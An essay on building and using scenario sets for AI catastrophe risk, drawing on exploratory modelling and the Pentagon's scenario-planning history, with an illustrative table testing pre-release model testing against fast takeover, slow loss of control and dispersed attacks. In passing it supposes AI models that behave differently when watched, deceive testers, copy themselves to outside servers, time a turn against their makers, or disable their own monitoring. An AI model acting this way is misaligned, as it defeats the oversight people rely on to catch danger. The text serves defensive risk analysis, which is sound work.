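A scenario defined by ranges of inputs is much less memorable than a story about a rogue AI. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments and a set of interviews on how people respond to such scenarios, reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. In the experiments, they combined several inputs into one, which can make a scenario both simpler and more accurate. Users preferred these versions, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in meaning. In an AI scenario, it would probably be reasonable to merge the speed of AI research with the speed at which companies adopt its results, but confusing to merge either with the accuracy of a safety test.

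The experts interviewed for the study found traditional written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more helpful for weighing and choosing between options. This suggests using both, with a story written for each box. But the study measured what people liked and thought useful, so it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

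### Choosing failures that differ

Scenarios selected only for the failures they expose can cluster. If 90% of a plan's failures come from one cause, the four worst runs may all be versions of the same event. Selecting only for variety, as in Scenario Diversity Analysis, can instead produce four very different futures in which the plan works.

Carlsen and colleagues (2016) use optimisation to choose a small set that satisfies both criteria. They applied the method to plans for dams and other infrastructure that could withstand climate change in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins in Africa. They introduced the criteria one at a time, which let them see how each changed the choice. Slides by Lempert (2016) also present the two approaches side by side, and include an example in which six climate futures represent a collection of 121.

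Davis describes a related idea, a "spanning set" of test cases. The aim is to choose a few scenarios so that a plan that succeeds in all of them will probably succeed in whatever actually happens. In a study of rapid long-range strikes with conventional weapons, exploratory analysis led to three kinds of test: one required a very fast response, one had moving targets, and one had targets deep underground. A weapon could easily pass one of these tests and fail the others. For a planner, these different requirements matter more than how different the cases sound as stories.

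### What could stand in for a simulator

Water agencies can check their models of rivers and reservoirs against decades of records, but nobody has a trustworthy simulator of AI catastrophe. Exploratory modelling needs a tool that turns assumptions into consequences, even if that tool can't predict what will happen, and a few crude ones can do this.

An event tree starts with an event, such as a company completing a dangerous AI model, and branches at each point where something might stop the harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on its causes, so one factor, such as a race between companies, can affect several steps at once. Touzet and colleagues explain how to adapt both to advanced AI.

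They also find that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what a model can do. A capability score is only the starting point for a risk calculation, because it leaves out who would use the model, against what target, and how successfully. They add that analysts tend to quantify whatever they can measure, when they should choose what to quantify based on the scenario. Bankes had criticized the same habit among builders of military models and warned that it biases their results.

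Touzet and colleagues also worry that estimates often treat the steps of a scenario as independent. Suppose a company tests its models before release and monitors them afterwards, and each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous models get past both. But if both safeguards fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can tell when people are watching it, nearly 10% could get past both. An exploratory analysis can vary the amount of overlap between these limits, along with the other uncertain inputs.

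Experts can supply the ranges for the inputs. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured interviews with experts whose accuracy the analyst has tested on questions with known answers. AI researchers disagreed strongly in the 2020 survey, which makes it hard to choose a single probability, but exploratory modelling can use the disagreement directly. If experts' estimates for an input range from 10% to 70%, the analyst runs the model across that whole range to see whether the disagreement affects the decision.

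Games are better suited to questions about how people would behave. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, the players, who have included senior officials, face a developing crisis and then its aftermath. They then return to the present and decide what to do now to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. A similar game with AI executives could explore whether they would delay a model after a worrying test if a competitor was about to release its own. A few games can't establish how often executives would delay, but they can reveal pressures and excuses that the analyst hadn't considered.

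For slow harms, a small model of how something spreads may be enough to start with. Davis and other RAND researchers built one that treats extremism like a disease, with rates of infection and recovery, a share of people who become immune, and random events that set off new outbreaks. Davis thinks an analyst can find the interesting combinations of these factors in about an hour. A comparable model of government offices coming to depend on AI might include how quickly they adopt it, how quickly staff lose the skills to check it, and how often a public failure makes an office reverse course. It might show which combinations let offices recover, though it couldn't predict a date.

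### Testing one safeguard against three harms

Suppose the plan is that leading AI companies test every new model before release and hold back any that prove dangerous. This plan prevents a catastrophe only if the danger is visible in a single model, the test detects it, the company holds the model back, and nobody else releases a model that can do the same harm.

The table gives an invented range for each step. The slow harm is a gradual loss of control, and the dispersed harm is a wave of attacks by many unconnected people using many different models. The last row gives the product of the lowest values and the product of the highest. The plan fails for a type of harm if it prevents fewer than half of the catastrophes of that type.

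| Step | Fast takeover | Slow loss of control | Dispersed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model shows the danger | 100% | 5–20% | 50–90% |
| The test detects it | 30–90% | 30–90% | 60–95% |
| The company holds the model back | 50–95% | 50–95% | 50–95% |
| Nobody releases an equivalent | 30–90% | 30–90% | 5–30% |
| **Catastrophes prevented** | 5–77% | 0.2–15% | 0.8–24% |

For slow and dispersed harms, the plan fails under every combination of values. Even a perfect test would raise the upper limits only to 17% and 26%, so within these ranges the plan fails however good the tests are. A critic can still reject the ranges. But to claim that testing would prevent half of all slow catastrophes, the critic would have to argue that the danger would appear in a single model at least 65% of the time, even with every other step at its most favourable value.

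The result for fast takeover depends on the inputs, so scenario discovery is useful here. Four evenly spaced values for each of the three uncertain steps give 64 cases, and the plan succeeds in only seven. Because failure is so common, a box of successes is more informative than a box of failures. A good one contains the eight cases in which the test detects at least 70% of dangerous models, the company holds back at least 80% of those, and there is at least a 70% chance that nobody releases an equivalent. The plan rarely succeeds outside this box, which contains six of the seven successes (86% coverage). Six of the eight cases in the box are successes (75% density).

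An analyst can now compare improvements to the plan. If better tests detect 90% of dangerous models in every case, the plan succeeds in 20 of the 64 cases, up from 7. If the tests stay the same but a law makes every developer use them and lets an inspector stop a release, the second and third conditions might improve to 95% and 90%. The plan then succeeds in 32 cases. With both changes, it succeeds in all 64. The law isn't always the better choice, because it achieves little if the tests detect half of the dangerous models or fewer.

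Neither change makes the plan work against slow or dispersed harms, which need other safeguards. Strengthening hospitals, banks and power networks may be more useful against dispersed attacks, since it works whichever model an attacker uses. To guard against a slow loss of control, a government could copy the water agency. It might check every year how many essential services could still run without AI, and commit in advance to retraining staff or limiting AI if the number fell below a set level.

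An analyst could apply the combined method of Carlsen and colleagues to these results to choose scenarios for closer study. The analyst might choose a fast takeover in which the test works but managers give in to pressure from a rival, a ministry that comes to depend on honest AI, and a wave of attacks with models that no one tested. Each exposes a different gap in the plan, whereas five more stories about an AI that deceives its testers would all expose the same one.

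A company that chose its own ranges could make weak testing look adequate. Bankes warned that models can provide "scientific costume" for self-serving views. Touzet and colleagues outline a possible arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The audit would be a real check only if the auditors could change the ranges and rerun the model themselves.

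## What happened when the Pentagon built a broad scenario set

A company or government can assemble a varied set of scenarios and then ignore it when deciding what to build or buy. The US Defense Department worked on such a set for more than 15 years, but its leaders hardly used it in the strategic review for which it was best suited. Michael Fitzsimmons (2019), a defence analyst who took part in the work, tells its history in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, a study for the U.S. Army War College. *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016) assesses the same effort at Congress's request, based on more than 30 interviews with officials and analysts.

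### From two wars to dozens of scenarios

In the 1990s the Pentagon replaced its standard planning scenario, a war in Europe, with two wars in which Iraq and North Korea each invaded a neighbour. Planners in 1993 generously assumed that American forces would have bases close to the enemy, little opposition in the air, safe waters near the coast and secure computer networks (Gunzinger 2013, *Shaping America's Future Military*). Forces designed for such conditions might manage a repeat of the 1991 Gulf War but struggle with anything harder.

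By 2002 officials in the defence secretary's office saw three problems. Each military service justified its budget with its own scenarios and data. Planning relied mostly on the Iraq–Korea pair and took little account of uncertainty. Senior leaders barely knew what the scenarios contained. To fix all three, the officials set up a joint process, later called Support for Strategic Analysis.

The policy office wrote each scenario, describing the enemy's aims, American objectives and the main uncertainties. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officers, decided how American forces would fight in it. The department's central analysis office then produced a "baseline", a package of data and results detailed enough for a computer model of the campaign. Other analysts could change the baseline's assumptions to see how the results changed.

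In 2002–03 the Pentagon's policy office tried to require studies of many versions of each war, varying the amount of warning, the enemy's strategy and the gap between conflicts. Davis reports that the analysts responsible called this unfeasible, because experienced officers would have had to write a new plan of operations for every version. They settled for one version of each war and a list of its assumptions.

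The process also drifted back to a few large conventional wars. Officials responded by ordering more scenarios about smaller operations, like those of the 1990s in Bosnia, Haiti and Somalia. In 2005 they shortened the scenarios, which had become too detailed for senior leaders to engage with. They also stopped listing alternative settings for the variables, because joint studies had used them so little. According to Fitzsimmons, some participants saw this as admitting defeat, since the process existed largely to vary such assumptions.

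The collection still grew after a defence review in 2006, when officials built a new library that covered counterterrorism, counterinsurgency and cooperation with foreign forces. They then combined scenarios into three alternative futures, each with a different series of conflicts over about ten years, so that planners could see what happened when crises overlapped. In the 2010 defence review, these futures helped set the standard for the size of American forces. By some accounts, the process had its greatest influence in 2009 and 2010.

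### The review that hardly used them

In April 2011 President Obama told the Pentagon to find $400 billion in savings over ten years, and in August a new budget law raised the target slightly. The department had to decide which missions it could still afford. Officials had designed the three alternative futures to help make such decisions.

The Joint Staff and the central analysis office began competing studies. Although both had helped run the scenario process, they chose to base their studies on current operations and existing war plans instead. When Leon Panetta, the new secretary of defence, issued planning guidance that year, officials removed every mention of the scenarios from the final draft. A working group in the autumn used them slightly more. It ended with a war game among the department's leaders, for which the organisers pieced together a few scenarios from several sources.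 By then it was November, and the budget was due. Fitzsimmons concludes that the scenario set had little influence on the resulting budget and strategy.

In the same year Christine Fox, who ran the central analysis office, stopped producing baselines and disbanded the team that modelled campaigns. Critics thought the models were so complex that even the modellers didn't fully understand the results, and suspected the services of using the models to justify programmes they already wanted. The services objected to the cuts because they valued common data.

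An attempt to revive the process in 2014 failed. Its last plan, finished in 2017, was never approved, and the staff produced no others in the next two years, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In 2019, seventeen years after officials set out to widen the range of planning, the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Strategy*, an audit for Congress, found that the services' own studies generally stayed close to the forces they had already planned and did not test key assumptions.

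The effort had some benefits. Davis's interviewees agreed that the shared data were valuable and that officers had learned how the other services fight. Fitzsimmons thinks the scenarios worked well for narrower decisions, such as choosing between designs for a weapon, which need depth more than variety. Neither Davis nor Fitzsimmons can show that the 2012 strategy would have been better if leaders had used the scenarios, but they have much stronger evidence about why leaders ignored them.

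### Why leaders ignored the scenarios

The managers of the process kept repeating that the scenarios were starting points, not predictions, but the services still fought over the assumptions. They could argue about whether the United States would really send troops to a certain continent, or how much aircraft parking an ally would provide at a certain airport. Nobody could prove such points either way, and the arguments regularly delayed the work. The services had reason to fight, because analysts rarely varied the assumptions, so anything in the baseline could become a requirement.

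An AI company has the same problem if its safety meetings keep debating whether a model could copy itself to an outside server by next year and never discuss what staff would do if one did. It would be quicker to write down both assumptions, that a model could and that it couldn't, and test the plan under each.

Detail was another cause, because studying a few scenarios in depth leaves less staff time for others. Suppose a team has 24 months of staff time, and a detailed scenario takes 12 months while a rough one takes one. The team can study two scenarios in detail or take a first look at all 24 cells of the grid used earlier to sort AI threat models. The Pentagon's habits and models led it to favour detail. The models had so many inputs that briefers sometimes answered senior officials' questions with "that is what the model said".

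Davis argues that one very severe version of each war can't cover all the others, because no version is the worst in every respect. Like the Soviet army in his earlier study, an enemy has to choose between attacking with little warning and attacking with more forces. An AI system that turned on its makers could face a similar trade-off. It might surprise everyone by acting early, when it controlled very little. It would control far more once companies and governments relied on it, but by then researchers would have had longer to detect its aims.

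A research funder can check for excessive depth by sorting its grants by the speed, actors, intent and warning in the catastrophes they study. If the newest grants pay for better simulations of a deceptive model but cover no new kind of catastrophe, the funder is repeating the Pentagon's mistake. Davis recommends first using simple models to find a spanning set, then studying only those few cases in detail.

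The need for consensus removed unusual ideas. Fitzsimmons gives the example of a mission that either the Army or the Marines could take on, where the easy compromise was to give each a part. Or a swarm of drones might be the best way to attack a target, but the drafters would choose another method because official doctrine did not yet cover swarms. He doesn't think the Pentagon could have done without cooperation, because the scenarios needed expertise from many offices and had little chance of affecting budgets unless those offices found them credible.

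A regulator who asked every leading AI company to approve a common scenario would probably see the same thing happen. The companies would accept a scenario about a terrorist with a stolen model more readily than one in which a company's managers hide a bad test result or use their own AI to gain political power. To check for this, the regulator could compare the first draft with the final one and ask who objected to whatever was removed. Mazarr and colleagues propose a "scenario skunkworks", a small team that constantly produces rough scenarios as candidates for fuller study. Such a team could at least write down an awkward idea before anyone could veto it.

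Finally, leaders preferred current plans to future scenarios. Secretaries of defence work regularly with commanders on current operations and war plans, but they saw the future scenarios only a few times a year. Robert Gates, Panetta's predecessor, received three documents setting out the alternative futures and left his deputy to sign all of them. Many commanders doubted that the scenarios were valid, and understandably preferred the current plans, which they knew well and might have to carry out. But the forces chosen in the review were for years ahead, when both the enemies and the weapons could be different.

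AI executives are at least as likely to think this way, since they deal every day with outages, reports of misuse and the next release. To check, a board member could read the papers for the last three decisions about a release or a safety budget. If those papers cite recent incidents and standard tests but none of the company's own scenarios, the scenario set, however good, isn't influencing those decisions.

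Fitzsimmons would base the detailed scenarios partly on current war plans, adjusted for expected changes, so that commanders would take them more seriously. Some officials told Davis that such plans are too closely tied to present-day thinking. This objection is stronger for an AI company that starts its scenarios from its recorded incidents, because those records don't capture gradual loss of control.

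Budgets made all of this harder, because a scenario that shows one service to be more useful than another threatens the other's funding. In Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, the former official Mara Karlin says the three offices in charge withdrew to work separately and avoided such choices, and that "right now, everybody wins."

Better procedures alone may not change this. Fitzsimmons cites two studies of Robert McNamara, who introduced far more formal analysis in the 1960s than earlier secretaries of defence. Both found that the analysis gave him neither more nor less power in bureaucratic battles than other secretaries. One concluded that a secretary's best hope was to choose a few major goals and pursue them with determination. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who insists on an answer to one neglected AI scenario may achieve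 more than a large scenario library that nobody senior reads.

### When a broad set can justify anything

Other critics had the opposite worry, that planners who are free to imagine any danger can justify any budget. Conetta and Knight (1998) made this argument in *Dueling with Uncertainty*, written for the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, four years before the joint process began. They criticized the "uncertainty hawks" whose ideas later shaped that process, quoting Davis as an example, along with James Winnefeld, Davis's co-author on the automated war games, who wanted to free planners from the "tyranny of scenario plausibility". In their view, after the Soviet collapse no actual enemy could justify a budget of $250 billion a year, so planners had turned to hypothetical ones.

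The 1997 defence review, for instance, used a set of unnamed "wild card" scenarios. It described each as improbable but gave better than even odds that at least one would happen. It is easy to produce such odds. If ten independent wild cards have a probability of 7% each, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

A planner who can't tell which of the ten wild cards will happen has to pay for protection against all of them, although on average fewer than one will happen. Each added wild card raises both the chance that at least one will happen and the cost of protection, so the argument never gives planners a reason to stop adding more.

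Fitzsimmons's historical account supports part of this criticism. Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons gave his officials a reason to refuse requests for larger conventional forces. Under Kennedy's broader strategy, every service could claim that its favourite programme added a useful option. But broad planning may not have caused the spending, since the services might have found other arguments for the same programmes. Gunzinger concludes that real operations and budget cuts changed American forces more than new planning policies did.

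Discarding every scenario that seems improbable would also be a mistake. Conetta and Knight's list of questionable scenarios includes a conflict with Germany, which has not happened, but also the defence of Ukraine or the Baltic states against Russia. Few planners would call the second scenario far-fetched after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Conetta and Knight accepted such scenarios as a way to identify warning signs or explore limits, but objected when planners used them to decide how large the forces should be. This distinction is the best answer to their own criticism. As Johansen argued, a scenario only has to be possible to be useful as a test. Before anyone spends heavily to guard against it, its advocates should estimate how likely it is, how much harm it would do, how far the proposed safeguard would reduce that harm, and what else the money could buy.

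Conetta and Knight estimate that the ability to fight the second of the two wars costs perhaps $50 billion a year, or $3 trillion over 60 years, though the two wars might overlap only once. They would pay this only if a delay in responding to the second war would be catastrophic for the country.

For AI, such a test rules out very little, because nearly every scenario in the set ends in catastrophe. A company could argue that it must build more powerful models first because a coup by a rival would be so terrible, and a regulator could cite almost any scenario to ask for wider powers. A fixed budget works better. If a funder has $10 million, and each of ten threats would cost $3 million to guard against separately, it can cover only three. That gives it a reason to look for safeguards that work against several threats at once, such as making hospitals and power networks harder to disable.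 Advocates of each scenario also have to say what they would give up to guard against it.

### A checklist for AI scenario sets

The Pentagon has since adopted some better rules. According to GAO, a February 2022 memo from the deputy secretary of defence requires analysts to examine several variations, offer more than one option and highlight their key assumptions. GAO counted its recommendations as implemented because of such memos, which is not evidence that leaders now decide differently.

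1. The authors state the dimensions on which the scenarios differ, such as speed, actors, intent and warning, and give the value of each for every scenario. Readers can then see whether a set of twenty scenarios is really two scenarios told ten times.
2. The authors list the combinations they excluded, with the reasons and the names of the people who decided. Readers can then tell an impossible scenario from one that somebody found inconvenient.
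3. Staff have tested the current plan against each scenario, changed at least one important assumption each time, and recorded what they would do differently as a result. The people who approve releases or budgets have seen the results.
4. A named person has to revise the set by a fixed date. GAO found that the Pentagon failed to keep its scenarios up to date partly because they were so detailed, and the 2022 memo still doesn't explicitly require updates. For AI even a yearly revision may be too slow, so the authors should also name events that would trigger an earlier one, such as an AI agent disabling its own monitoring.
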